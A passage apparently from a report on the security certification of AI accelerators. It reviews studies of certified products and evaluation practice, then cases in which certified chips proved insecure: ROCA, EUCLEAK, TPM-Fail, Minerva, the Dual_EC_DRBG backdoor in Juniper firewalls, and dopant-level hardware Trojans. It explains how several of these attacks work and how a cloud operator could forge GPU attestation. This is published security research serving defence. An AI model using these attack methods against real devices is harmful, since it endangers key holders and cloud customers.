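The accelerators missing from both lists may still have certificates, because modules leave the lists once they are certified. The H100 itself was on neither list in late November. NIST describes the under-test list as a marketing service for vendors, and both lists have entries that NIST counts but does not display. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016), a page last updated in November 2026, reports over 1,000 active validated modules, and a block inside an accelerator could be among them under an unfamiliar code name. NIST's lists do not cover Common Criteria, which has its own public register of certified products.

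### Certified parts around an uncertified accelerator

An AI server can contain several certified modules even if its accelerators have never been evaluated. The main processor may have a validated security coprocessor, and the storage drives and network card may have validated encryption. Hewlett Packard Enterprise has submitted several generations of iLO, the controller for managing its servers remotely, for certification.

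Validated encryption on a storage drive makes it less likely that someone who steals the drive can read a model's weights. A validated network card can protect the same weights on their way to another server. But the accelerator has to work on unencrypted data, and neither certificate provides evidence of how well the accelerator protects that data.

There is a similar gap in certification for the GPU's memory. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron all supply NVIDIA with memory and have storage products on NIST's lists, but none of the entries displayed is for high-bandwidth memory. A company's certificate for an encrypted drive gives a buyer no assurance about the memory stacks beside a GPU.

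The table separates the accelerators from the other products.

| Product | Certificate or status | What is inside | What is outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | FIPS 140-3 Level 2, certificate 5446 | Defined in the security policy; Corsec's announcement gives only the GPU's name | The server and other GPUs; the announcement leaves open the compute cores, memory and links |
| AMD Instinct, Google TPU, AWS Trainium, Microsoft Maia, Intel Gaudi, Huawei Ascend | No entry under these names in NIST's pending lists of November 2026 | No known module | The whole accelerator, unless it has a certificate under another name |
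| NVIDIA Vera PSC | In FIPS 140-3 review on 6 November 2026; no longer displayed on 23 November | Apparently a security controller in a server processor | NVIDIA's GPUs |
| NVIDIA DRIVE OS virtualization software | Common Criteria EAL4 with ALC_FLR.1 | Software that separates virtual machines in a vehicle | The contents of each virtual machine; data-centre GPUs |
| AMD EPYC "Genoa" coprocessor | FIPS 140-3 Level 1, certificate 4941 | Firmware and two circuits that check a signature at start-up | The rest of the processor; Instinct GPUs |
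| AMD "Granite Ridge" and "Phoenix2" coprocessors | FIPS 140-3 Level 1, certificates 5583 and 5584 | Security coprocessors in PC chips | The rest of each chip; Instinct GPUs |
| AWS Nitro Card Security Engine | In the finalisation stage of FIPS 140-3 on 5 June 2026 | An encryption engine on a Nitro card | Trainium accelerators |
| Google Titan-BPN and River Redux | CMVP certificates 5166 and 5165 | Cryptographic modules whose names do not identify a host machine | No stated connection with a TPU |

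The "NVIDIA-Certified Systems" label is a different kind of certification. NVIDIA says its own engineers evaluate its partners' servers for performance, functionality, scalability and security. The tests cover things such as training speed and network bandwidth and, for data-centre servers, "system-level security and hardware-based key management". The label may help a customer choose a server that works well with NVIDIA's GPUs, but it is not independent evidence about the security of NVIDIA's chips, because NVIDIA sets the tests and judges the results.

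## Studies of certified products and of evaluation practice

Hardly any AI accelerators hold certificates, so nobody can yet study how certified accelerators have fared as a group, and evidence on how well evaluation works has to come from other products. The largest study is *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), from Masaryk University. It collected the public documents behind 1,631 active and 3,725 archived Common Criteria certificates and used software to match the products to known vulnerabilities.

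### Known flaws in certified products

The US National Vulnerability Database lists the vendor, name and version of each product affected by a reported flaw. To match a certificate to these products, the researchers' program looks for an entry with the same vendor and a matching version, and accepts it if the product name is close enough to the certificate's title. Two of the researchers checked the results for 100 certificates and judged 89 per cent of the matches correct.

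That figure measures false alarms, not missed flaws. The program found a product entry in the database for only 684 certificates, and at least one vulnerability for 362. Those 362 are about 7 per cent of all the certificates, but 53 per cent of those the program could match. Neither percentage is a good estimate of the share of certified products with a known flaw. In the first, every unmatched product counts as having no known flaw. The second is probably too high, because products often enter the database when someone reports a flaw in them.

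Smartcards rarely appear in the database because their makers do not normally report flaws there. The researchers excluded smartcards from the rest of the analysis, so the results provide little evidence about the products that undergo the toughest attack tests.

About 59 per cent of the vulnerabilities became public after the product was certified. The other 41 per cent were public beforehand. Vendors may have fixed these flaws in the certified versions, and public documents seldom mention such fixes, so the evaluators were not necessarily careless. The most common types of vulnerability, led by buffer overflows (writing past the end of a memory area), were much the same as in open-source software.

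Readers cannot estimate the detection rate *d* from the study, because the public record contains only products that passed. It does not show how many flaws the laboratories found and the vendors corrected before certification.

### Stricter requirements and milder flaws

Janovsky and colleagues also tested whether products with stricter assurance requirements had fewer or less severe vulnerabilities while their certificates were valid. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two rankings and ranges from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). A negative value means stricter requirements went with fewer or less severe vulnerabilities.

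| Requirement | Number of flaws | Average severity |
|---|---:|---:|
| Evaluation assurance level as a whole | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Configuration management, scope (ALC_CMS) | −0.07 | −0.35 |
| Configuration management, capabilities (ALC_CMC) | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN) | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage (ATE_COV) | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Independent testing (ATE_IND) | −0.05 | −0.29 |
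| Interface specification (ADV_FSP) | −0.06 | −0.24 |
| Security objectives (ASE_OBJ) | −0.07 | −0.14 |
| Security requirements (ASE_REQ) | −0.07 | −0.12 |
| Procedures for fixing flaws (ALC_FLR) | 0.06 | 0.14 |

Seven of the nine individual requirements have a statistically detectable relationship with the number of flaws, but it is too weak to matter to a buyer. The relationship with severity is clearer, and six requirements pass the researchers' test. The researchers call this relationship strong, which seems overstated, because a correlation of −0.35 accounts for only about 12 per cent of the variation in the rankings.

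It also does not show that strict evaluation makes flaws milder. Severity scores are higher for flaws that an attacker can exploit over a network, so if makers of network products tend to choose lower assurance levels, the same pattern would appear even if evaluation had no effect. Differences between vendors may also contribute. The largest correlations are for configuration management (tracking versions and components), and a company that does this well probably writes better code with or without an evaluator. The program also counted flaws in parts of a product outside the target of evaluation.

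The last row of the table suggests a further problem, which is that a low vulnerability count can mean either that a product is sound or that its vendor does not look for flaws. The correlation in that row is 0.06, so vendors with formal procedures for fixing flaws had slightly more recorded vulnerabilities, probably because they find and report more of them. The researchers tested only for negative correlations, but one this high would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time in a sample of this size.

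For a GPU buyer, a high assurance level is therefore only weak evidence that accidental flaws will be less severe. The study provides no evidence about backdoors or hardware Trojans, which vulnerability databases seldom record.

### Certified products that depend on one another

A certified product often contains another certified product. Certified passport software, for example, runs on a certified chip. *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) mapped these links among 5,394 products. It used a program that separates reused components from references to earlier versions, with an error rate of about 10 per cent. About 62 per cent of smartcard products reused a certified component, compared with fewer than 3 per cent of products outside smartcards and related devices.

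Reuse lets a laboratory examine a chip once, in depth, so that later evaluators don't have to repeat the work, but it also means that a flaw in one chip can affect many certified products. In November 2023, 23 per cent of smartcards with valid certificates relied on ten products, all of them chips. The researchers checked 245 references to such widely used products by hand and found that 69 per cent came from products that contained the whole component and would probably inherit a serious flaw in it.

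The German and Dutch schemes require a new assessment of a product's oldest component every 18 months. Janovsky and colleagues found component certificates older than that in 1 per cent of Dutch smartcard evaluations, 19 per cent of French ones and 23 per cent of German ones, although some reassessments may be unpublished. Fourteen products relied on a component whose certificate had already been archived when their own certificates were issued.

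GPU makers could copy the smartcard approach by using one thoroughly evaluated security controller in several generations of chips. This would make a demanding evaluation more affordable, but a flaw in the controller would affect all of those generations.

### How evaluations go wrong

Patel (2026), in *SoK*, a "systematization of knowledge", describes what happens during an evaluation, which these statistics do not cover. Patel, who tested products at an accredited US laboratory, sorts the recurring failures into nine classes and uses published cases as examples because clients' results are confidential.

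| Class | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| E1 Scoping | The target of evaluation is too large, too small, or leaves important functions to its surroundings |
| E2 Profile conformance | The product lacks something its protection profile requires |
| E3 Requirement coverage | The product behaves differently from its security target |
| E4 Evidence | The vendor's documents or the laboratory's records do not support the verdict |
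| E5 Cryptography | The vendor cannot document or demonstrate cryptography that it obtained from others |
| E6 Functional testing | Testing is thinnest where the product is hardest to test |
| E7 Vulnerability analysis | Buyers imagine an open-ended attack, but the laboratory makes a limited search |
| E8 Guidance | The vendor's instructions do not lead to the certified configuration |
| E9 Drift | The product or its settings change after certification |

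Scoping errors affect the rest of the evaluation. If the target is too large, the vendor has to supply evidence for parts it does not control, and the evaluation stalls. A GPU maker that included the memory stacks, for example, would need design documents from the memory supplier. If the target is too small, the certificate leaves out features that customers use. A vendor can also assume that something outside the product performs a function, such as a company directory that checks passwords. Each assumption may be reasonable, but together they can leave little to evaluate. Patel blames sales pressure to certify as much as possible, or consultants looking for the smallest claim that will pass.

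The cryptographic failures arise because vendors usually understand this part of their product least. They buy the algorithms as a library and the source of randomness as part of someone else's chip. Patel describes three ways in which this causes trouble:

- An algorithm certificate may cover the library but not the key size, processor or patched version that the product uses. The laboratory cannot make up for this by doing its own tests.
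- The supplier of the random-number source may refuse to explain how it works. Even with an explanation, the assessment can call for more raw output than the device can store, so evaluators write scripts to move the data off in pieces.
- The vendor must demonstrate that the product destroys old keys. Flash memory spreads its writes across many cells to reduce wear, so a copy can survive after the software has reported the key erased.

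Accelerator makers are likely to face the first two problems, since chip designers commonly buy ready-made circuit blocks. The missing information then has to come from another company, which usually causes a long delay rather than a false certificate.

Functional testing has gaps that a certificate does not show. To check how a product handles an internal failure, the laboratory may need a special build from the vendor, so it tests something slightly different from what customers receive. It also tests requirements one at a time. For a GPU, it could check memory isolation, sharing between users and encrypted links separately and miss a mistake in how they interact.

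Patel acknowledges that this evidence comes from one evaluator at one laboratory, who worked mainly on cryptographic tests of network and server products under the US scheme from 2019 to 2021. Vulnerability analysis is the class furthest from Patel's own experience. The taxonomy gives no frequencies, so a buyer cannot tell how common a given failure is.

### Who chooses and pays the laboratory

Anderson and Fuloria in 2009, and Murdoch, Bond and Anderson in 2012, argued that certification suffers from bad incentives. As Patel summarises their case, the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory, and this creates a "market for lemons", an economist's term for a market in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad. A strict laboratory takes more of the vendor's time and money, but its certificate looks the same to buyers as one from a lenient laboratory, so vendors have little reason to pay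 for strictness. Janovsky and colleagues also see a conflict of interest that encourages laboratories to pass products that should fail.

Defenders of the system can point to several safeguards. Under NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025), laboratories need accreditation, receive monitoring visits and can face suspension. Government reviewers read their reports. Laboratories also have a reputation to protect, because poor reports delay their customers and could lead them to lose their accreditation and the business that depends on it. Some evidence suggests that review has an effect. Patel cites a 2015 security target from the Canadian scheme whose revision history records that the vendor enlarged the target of evaluation in response to the certifier's comments.

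These safeguards work best where the rules prescribe the tests. An evaluator who must try every listed encryption option has little room to be lenient. But no rule can prescribe how to find an unknown flaw, and Patel observes that the depth of vulnerability analysis depends on the evaluator's skill, curiosity and remaining time. The conflict of interest is therefore probably most harmful in the search for hidden flaws, the part of the evaluation that matters most to a buyer worried about backdoors.

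Government review can also weaken when there is a backlog. To shorten its queue, the CMVP introduced interim validations, which last two years instead of five. According to NIST's manual, these involve less oversight and more reliance on the laboratory. atsec's *Highlights from ICMC 2025* counts more than 147 interim validations since June 2024. In slides for the testing company Lightship, Lawlor (2025) estimated that the whole programme had about 15 staff and reported that it planned lighter, focused reviews for some modules.

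Outsiders cannot measure how much any of this matters, because laboratories' detailed methods and results are confidential. A fair test would be to send the same deliberately flawed product to several laboratories and compare what they found.

### How long validation takes

The CMVP's queue was very long for several years. Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue* reports that only 19 modules had completed FIPS 140-3 validation by February 2024, although the programme began accepting modules in 2022. Lawlor counted 236 modules in process in September 2025 and seven validations in August and September. sec-certs has dated histories for two hardware modules that went through the queue around this time.

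| Module | Waiting for review | Review and comments | Reached final stage |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Intel FNIC Control Plane | 250 days | 91 days | 14 May 2026 |
| AWS Nitro Card Security Engine | 329 days | 48 days | 5 June 2026 |

The Nitro module was on the list for at least 377 days and spent most of that time waiting. The CMVP and the laboratory needed only 48 days for the review and the comments that followed.

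The queue has since become much shorter. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026) shows 244 modules in process on 24 July, and NIST listed 181 on 30 November. Only 13 of the modules displayed in November were waiting for a reviewer, nine of them since 28 October or later. The other four were SK hynix storage drives that had been waiting since 2025.

CMVP review still takes months. According to Archer (2026), in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*, the company SafeLogic submitted a software module on 19 May 2026. On 30 November, 195 days later, the CMVP was still resolving comments on it. A vendor submitting a module now should probably allow at least six months. atsec's *Updates on the ACMVP at ICMC 2026* describes NIST's work on automating parts of validation.

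These times leave out the laboratory's work, which for the H100 seems to have taken longer than the government's part.

### Patches and the certified version

Patel's last class, drift, occurs after certification. When a security patch arrives, the customer can either install it and run an uncertified version, or keep the certified version with its known flaw. An administrator might also enable an old encryption option for one customer, or forget to turn off a diagnostic feature. The device then no longer matches the configuration the laboratory examined, and nothing warns the owner.

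Choosing between an unpatched validated module and a patched one that isn't validated is especially awkward for US federal agencies, because NIST regards unvalidated cryptography as giving no protection. Data encrypted by the patched module formally counts as unencrypted, even though that module is very likely the safer of the two.

Vendors can use most of the twelve kinds of submission in NIST's manual to update a certificate without starting again. Even if a change has no effect on security, an accredited laboratory must confirm this independently, test the new version and submit the results. Fixes for publicly listed vulnerabilities have their own route. Under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, the CMVP waived its fee for such fixes, handled them faster than other updates and left the expiry date unchanged, according to atsec's *Zen, or the Art of FIPS Certificate Maintenance* (2020).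 Changes that fit none of the update routes require a full validation.

Common Criteria has a similar process for minor changes, called maintenance updates. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 updates for products in which a vulnerability had become public after certification. One included an instruction to users to keep the vulnerable feature switched off. Another, issued three years after certification, fixed three flaws that were public before the product was certified. Several included the argument that the flaw lay outside the target of evaluation, but the supporting analysis was confidential. An up-to-date certificate therefore does not always mean that the vendor has fixed the product.

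### The end of FIPS 140-2 certificates

Certificates can also lose value because the standard changes. NIST set 21 September 2026 as the last day agencies could use FIPS 140-2 modules in new systems, after which the certificates would move to a Historical List. Gervis (2025), in *What Happens on September 21, 2026?*, explains that vendors cannot use historical certificates to support new federal purchases. Agencies may keep the modules in existing systems, and *FIPS 140-2 Expiration*, a vendor's guide, notes that moving a certificate to the list does not revoke it.

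A module with only a FIPS 140-2 certificate, such as a network card, was as secure after that date as before, but an agency could no longer choose it for a new AI server based on that certificate. The H100's certificate is under FIPS 140-3, so the change does not affect it. Full FIPS 140-3 certificates last five years. The one for Google's Inline Crypto Engine, for example, runs from 30 October 2026 to 29 October 2031, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 Processing updates*.

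### A chip with two years on the market

An accelerator is on the market for about two years before its successor arrives, and these delays can take up much of that time. If a maker sent a new GPU to the laboratory on the day it went on sale, testing took a year, and the CMVP took as long as it did for the Nitro module, the certificate would arrive just as the next generation replaced the chip. If the maker instead finished testing before launch and the CMVP took six months, the chip would be certified for three-quarters of its time on the market. Makers can therefore avoid much of the delay by testing earlier, at least now that the queue is shorter.

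A late certificate still has some value, because data centres use accelerators for years after buying them. But the firmware may have changed several times by the time the certificate is issued. If a maker releases new firmware every three months and each revalidation takes four months, every version will be replaced before it is certified.

The maker could avoid this by drawing the cryptographic boundary around circuits and boot code that never change. The certificate would then remain valid through most firmware updates, but it would not cover the firmware that manages the GPU and its memory, where many accidental flaws are likely to be. A wider boundary would provide more assurance at first, but firmware updates would end that assurance sooner.

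Attestation could at least show when a product has drifted from its certified configuration. Patel recommends that products have a command to report whether they are still in that configuration, and a GPU that signs measurements of its firmware already does part of this. If NVIDIA marked which of its published reference values belong to a certified version, customers could check automatically whether the certificate still applied to the machine they were renting.

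## Certified products that turned out to be insecure

Vulnerability statistics cover thousands of certified products but rarely show why an evaluation missed a particular flaw. Outside researchers have found better explanations by examining individual products. Janovsky and colleagues name ROCA, Minerva and TPM-Fail as critical flaws in products with high assurance levels, and at least two other cases are as informative.

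None of these products is an AI accelerator. Most are small chips that store keys and sign messages, which is also much of what the security processors on an H100 do.

| Case | Certification | When it became public | Where the flaw was |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROCA: guessable keys from Infineon chips | FIPS 140-2; Common Criteria EAL5+ | 2017, after at least 5 years | In the certified code |
| EUCLEAK: a side channel in Infineon chips | Common Criteria, up to EAL6+ with the strictest attack testing | 2024, after about 14 years | In the certified code |
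| TPM-Fail: a timing leak in an STMicroelectronics chip | FIPS 140-2 Level 2; Common Criteria EAL4+ | 2019 | In the certified code |
| Minerva: a timing leak in Athena smartcards | FIPS 140-2; Common Criteria | 2019, after about 10 years | In functions that the security claims excluded |
| Dual_EC_DRBG: a predictable random-number generator | Approved by NIST | 2007 | In the standard |

### Guessable RSA keys from Infineon chips

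An RSA public key contains a large number *N*, the product of two secret primes. Its security depends on the device picking those primes at random from an enormous range, so that nobody can work back from *N* to the primes. Infineon, a German company, is one of the largest makers of security chips. Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, discovered that its chips picked primes from a far smaller range than they should have. Every prime had the form

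*p* = *kM* + (65537ᵃ mod *M*).

*M* is a fixed number, the product of the first several dozen primes (2 × 3 × 5 × 7 and so on). The chip chose only *k* and *a* at random.

For example, an ordinary large prime can leave any of 48 remainders when divided by 210 (2 × 3 × 5 × 7). Infineon's primes can leave only 12, because the remainders of the powers of 65537 repeat after 12 steps. With the much larger *M* that the chips used, the primes can leave only a tiny fraction of the possible remainders. In a 512-bit key, each prime is 256 bits long but has only 99 random bits, 37 from *k* and 62 from *a*.

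An attacker can exploit this with Coppersmith's algorithm, a method from the 1990s that recovers a whole prime from about half of its bits. The attacker guesses *a*, which gives the remainder, and the algorithm then finds *k*. With the full *M*, there were far too many values of *a* to try. But the remainder gave many more bits than the algorithm needs, so the researchers could drop some of the small primes from *M*. That left enough known bits and far fewer remainders to guess.

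The attack requires only the public key. Breaking a 2048-bit key takes at most 100 years on one processor core, or about five weeks on 1,000 cores. The product of two such primes, which is part of the public key, shows the same pattern as the primes, so anyone can recognise a weak key in microseconds and attack only the keys worth the computing time.

The keys would have passed ordinary functional tests because both factors were prime and signatures made with the keys were valid. The title of a German certificate for one of the chips lists the RSA library, so the flaw seems to have been within the target of evaluation. Nemec and colleagues write that Infineon provided the library for certification only as compiled code. EAL5 requires the developer to make source code available, so they may be describing only the form in which customers received the library.

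The researchers found the flaw without the source code or the compiled code, by generating many keys on Infineon's cards and noticing that the remainders were unevenly distributed. A laboratory could have found it the same way if it had checked. The researchers blame secrecy for the delay in finding the flaw, and criticise the Common Criteria attack-potential rating for giving products credit for secrecy.

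Nemec and colleagues found weak keys on 55 per cent of a random sample of 130,152 Estonian identity cards. According to anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017), Estonia blocked the affected cards on 3 November 2017 and began a national replacement programme, and officials had found no evidence of misuse. Dark Reading's *Factorization Bug Exposes Millions of Crypto Keys to ROCA Exploit* reported at least 760,000 confirmed weak keys, and Nemec and colleagues estimated that the flaw affected at least tens of millions of devices. Many of these devices hold the library in read-only memory, so Infineon could not correct them after delivery.

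### Fourteen years of a side channel

Infineon's chips also had a flaw in their code for ECDSA, a signature method based on elliptic curves. For each signature, the chip picks a new secret number *k*, called a nonce, and computes

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*) mod *n*,

where *h* is a hash of the message, *d* is the private key and *n* is a public constant. The chip publishes *s* together with *r*, which it calculates from *k*. Anyone who learns *k* for a single signature can rearrange the equation and calculate *d*.

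In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) obtained the nonce *k* from the step that computes its inverse, *k*⁻¹. Infineon computed the inverse with the extended Euclidean algorithm, a series of divisions with remainders. The time each division takes depends on the numbers involved, and an electromagnetic probe held just above the chip can pick up the timing. Infineon had tried to prevent such leaks by first multiplying the nonce by a random mask, but the mask was so short that an attacker could try every possible value.

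Roche worked this out on a cheap programmable smartcard with a similar chip, onto which he could load keys he already knew. The card could also verify signatures, which involves no secrets, so Infineon had protected that operation less and its timing was easier to study. He then applied the attack to a YubiKey, a small device for logging in to websites. An attacker has to open the device and take measurements for a few minutes, then analyse them for up to a day. The basic equipment cost about €10,000. Roche also used an oscilloscope that added €30,000, but was confident that a cheaper one would have been enough.

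This flaw was in the certified code, and Common Criteria evaluations repeatedly missed it. Roche counts about 80 evaluations of the affected chips and code from 2010 to 2024, all at one of the two strictest grades of vulnerability analysis. If each had independently had a 5 per cent chance of finding the flaw, the chance of all 80 missing it would have been under 2 per cent. Either each evaluation had a very small chance of finding it, or the later ones mostly relied on the results of earlier ones. Smartcard evaluations often reuse earlier work, so the second explanation is at least part of the reason.

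Evaluators may also have considered the algorithm safe. Roche knew of no earlier side-channel attack on this version of it, and academic researchers had described it as apparently secure only a few years before. A laboratory working from a list of known attacks would not have found this one on it. However, the algorithm's running time visibly varied, which is a warning sign in any calculation that uses a secret, and this variation led Roche to look more closely.

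Roche spent two years on the project, with long pauses, and at one point gave it up. His total effort may not have been much greater than the three person-months that ENISA expects laboratories to spend on a new chip. A laboratory has to divide that time among many kinds of attack, whereas he could concentrate on one suspicious calculation.

Infineon developed a fix within about three months of Roche's report. It offered him a corrected chip to test, but he declined because he could not check the change properly without source code, and he left the testing to the evaluation laboratory. Most chips already in use will keep the flaw until their owners replace them.

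### Two timing leaks: TPM-Fail and Minerva

Attackers can sometimes recover an ECDSA private key by timing signatures, without a probe or an oscilloscope. If signing is faster when the nonce begins with several zeros, they can identify the signatures with such nonces by their speed. The attacker learns a little about the key from each one, and can combine enough of them to find the key using a mathematical technique called lattice reduction.

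*TPM-FAIL* (Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues, 2019) found this leak in trusted platform modules (TPMs). A TPM stores a computer's keys and signs reports about the software the computer has started, roughly as attestation hardware does for a GPU. On a chip from STMicroelectronics, each additional leading zero in the nonce shortened the calculation by about 200,000 cycles of the computer's processor. Fewer than 40,000 signatures were enough to recover the key.

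The protection profile for the STMicroelectronics chip requires resistance to timing attacks, so the laboratory missed a flaw it was supposed to look for. The researchers informed the company in May 2019, and by September they had confirmed that a new version resisted their attack. They also recovered the key from Intel's firmware TPM over a local network by timing 45,000 connections to a server.

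The smartcards studied in *Minerva*, by Jančár, Sedláček and colleagues, had almost the same leak but passed certification for a different reason. *Minerva* recovered the key of an Athena IDProtect card from 2,100 signatures. The card contained a certified chip whose cryptographic library had two versions of its signature function, which the chip's security target described as secure and fast. Athena's card used the fast version, although the security target warned that it had no protection against certain side channels and "must not be used for secure data".

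*Minerva*, a web page by the researchers' group, CRoCS at Masaryk University, explains how the card's own certifications missed this. The Common Criteria evaluation excluded ECDSA from the security requirements. The FIPS 140-2 documents included a claim of side-channel resistance, but the standard did not require the laboratory to test it, and FIPS 140-3 still does not require such testing at Level 2, the H100's level. Each document accurately described what the laboratory had examined, but a buyer would have had to read all of them, including the one for the chip inside the card, to notice the problem.

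### A predictable generator in a NIST standard

Dual_EC_DRBG is the closest known case to a certified backdoor. The US National Security Agency (NSA) designed this random-number generator, and NIST included it in a standard, so laboratories could validate products that used it.

The generator uses two public constants, *P* and *Q*, which are points on an elliptic curve. It is easy to multiply a point by a number, but nobody has published a practical way to work out the number from the result. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, set out how the generator works and how someone could predict its output:

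1. The generator keeps a secret number *s*, called its state.
2. It multiplies *Q* by *s* and outputs most of the digits of the result.
3. It multiplies *P* by *s* and uses the result as its next state.
4. Suppose whoever chose the constants knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. That person can multiply the point from step 2 by *d*. Since *d* × *sQ* = *s* × *dQ* = *sP*, this gives the next state.

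The output leaves out 16 bits of the point, so an attacker who knows *d* has to try about 65,000 possibilities, which takes a computer very little time. The attacker can then predict everything the generator produces, including encryption keys. Someone who doesn't know *d* cannot find it from the constants, and sees output that looks random enough for most purposes.

Validation could not have exposed the problem, because a correct implementation of the generator passes the tests and matches the standard whether or not somebody has kept *d*. Nobody has publicly proved that the NSA kept *d* for the constants in the standard, but the design made it possible to do so.

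Outside cryptographers noticed this quickly. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson described the attack in 2007, but NIST did not advise against using the generator until 2013. The flaw lasted because NIST was slow to act on public research, and more laboratory testing would not have changed that.

Juniper Networks, a maker of network equipment, added the generator to its NetScreen firewalls in 2008, after the attack was public. It replaced the standard's *Q* with its own. Juniper said that a second, older generator processed the output, which would have hidden the digits an attacker needs. But Checkoway and colleagues found that the older generator never ran in the default configuration, because two parts of the program shared a loop counter and the first part set it to its final value before the second part began.

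The same release included other changes that helped an attacker. The firewall sends a random number unencrypted at the start of each connection, and the release lengthened it from 20 bytes to 32. An attacker needs at least 26 bytes to recover the generator's state. Any of these changes could have been an honest mistake or a harmless design choice. The researchers had years of firmware to compare and still could not establish whether anyone had planned them. An evaluator who saw only one version would have had a harder task.

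The code also contained the checks FIPS required to detect repeated output from the older generator, but they were in the loop that never ran. An evaluator who read the code quickly could have seen the approved generator and its checks and concluded that nothing was wrong.

Intruders later exploited this design by replacing Juniper's *Q* with another, presumably one for which they knew *d*. They could then record and decrypt traffic on customers' private connections. *On Juniper backdoor* (2015), a post by the cryptographer Matthew Green on the blog Cryptography Engineering, dates the change to 2012. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues, 2016) describes a second, simpler backdoor in the password check. Juniper announced in December 2015 that an internal review had found unauthorised code.

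To confirm the attack, the researchers put their own *Q* into a real firewall and decrypted a connection. They also had to change the stored answers in the generator's self-test to match its new output. The intruders' altered code reached Juniper's customers in Juniper's own releases, so for them it was similar to malicious firmware signed with a stolen key.

### A paperclip and a PIN pad

Much simpler attacks can also defeat physical protection. Patel mentions a certified PIN-entry device, the keypad shoppers use to pay by card. Researchers defeated it by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto an internal communication line.

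The attack didn't require breaking encryption or opening a chip. A device can have sensors that respond when someone removes the cover and still leave a useful wire within reach from another direction. The wiring on an accelerator board could be exposed in the same way.

### The case for the evaluators

Defenders of certification can reasonably object that the public hears only about its failures, because the flaws that vendors correct during an evaluation stay confidential. Patel describes typical flaws without naming products, such as a device accepting an outdated protocol that its documentation says it rejects, or a certificate chain that the evaluator has deliberately broken. The second flaw could let an attacker impersonate a trusted server, so finding and fixing it makes the product considerably safer.

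The best evidence would be a count of such corrections, with their severity and the number of products tested, but Patel does not give one. The examples show that prescribed tests catch real faults, but a standard test can provoke these faults in minutes, unlike the ones in Infineon's chips.

The Minerva research allows a small comparison between certified and uncertified code. Jančár and colleagues tested 13 software libraries for the timing leak and found it in five. CRoCS lists 12 smartcards that the group tested, and only one leaked. Security certification is routine for smartcard chips and much less so for general software libraries, so this is mildly encouraging. But a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in ten, and several of the cards come from the same makers. Passing this test is also little evidence of resistance to attacks it does not cover. One card that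 passed was based on Infineon's SLE78, the chip family in which Roche later found his side channel.

Another argument for certification is that good smartcard chips remain hard to attack. The YubiKey attack requires physical possession, specialised skills, custom software and often the victim's password. Roche himself recommends that people keep using the affected devices, because they are safer than logging in without a security chip. In 2021, his company broke a Google security key that used a chip from another maker, NXP, but needed about 10 hours with the device.

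This argument is sound for side channels, although the cost falls once someone has published the method. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) reports that the security company NCC Group was asked in late 2024 to duplicate Roche's attack. The argument does not apply to ROCA, because anyone with a public key and enough computing power could exploit it from anywhere.

The last objection, which is valid, is that a handful of famous failures does not show how often certified products fail. Thousands of products have held Common Criteria certificates, and researchers publish successful attacks much more often than failed ones. Nobody knows how many certified chips have withstood an attempt as persistent as Roche's. The famous cases could also understate the failure rate, since many products have probably never faced such an attempt and may have flaws that nobody has found.

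### Lessons for an accelerator's security processor

EUCLEAK shows that a chip can pass the strictest attack testing and still have a practical side channel in its main signature function. The H100's Level 2 certificate rests on much lighter testing in this area, so it gives even less reason to rule out a similar leak. However, the flaw in Infineon's library is not evidence that the H100 has one, because the H100's security processors run different code.

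The cases also suggest that a cloud operator could be a more serious attacker than a thief. To use Roche's attack, a thief has to take a YubiKey and return it before the owner notices. A cloud operator already has the GPU and can make it sign as many attestation reports as an attack requires. The operator would need the signing key from only one GPU to produce reports that appear to come from genuine, protected hardware while running customers' work on a machine it had altered.

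A GPU maker could correct some of these flaws more easily than Infineon could. NVIDIA could replace a faulty signature routine in the H100's driver-supplied firmware with an ordinary update. But it could not change the boot code or the identity key, so the only complete remedy for a flaw like ROCA's in either would be to replace the chip.

These cases provide much less evidence about deliberate sabotage. ROCA, EUCLEAK, TPM-Fail and Minerva all appear to be accidents, and researchers found them by collecting keys, timing signatures or recording emissions while the devices were in normal use. A dormant hardware Trojan has no similar effects to observe, so the lack of a well-documented Trojan in a certified chip is only weak evidence that there are none.

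## Experiments on hidden circuits in chips

Because a dormant hardware Trojan gives nothing away, researchers who want to know which tests would catch one have to make their own.

### Altered doping in a random-number generator

Chip makers dope silicon with two types of impurity, and using the wrong type in certain places can permanently fix a circuit's output at 0 or 1. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2014), Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues used this to sabotage circuits without adding any transistors or wires. They worked with layouts and simulations and did not make a chip.

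The first target was a design based on the random-number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The generator uses physical noise to set two secret 128-bit numbers, a key and a counter. It then encrypts the counter with the key to produce its random output. Someone trying to guess an output faces 2¹²⁸ possibilities, far too many for any computer to try.

The Trojan freezes the whole key and 96 bits of the counter at values the attacker chose. The other 32 bits of the counter allow about 4.3 billion possibilities, and an ordinary computer can try them all within minutes. The Trojan changes the doping of four of the 32 transistors in each frozen bit's storage cell, or 896 transistors in total.

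The altered generator passed NIST's statistical tests for random numbers, because encrypted output looks random even when few of the input bits change. It could also pass the chip's self-test, which runs the generator on a fixed input at each start-up and reduces the output to a 32-bit checksum. An attacker can search in advance for frozen values that give the expected checksum.

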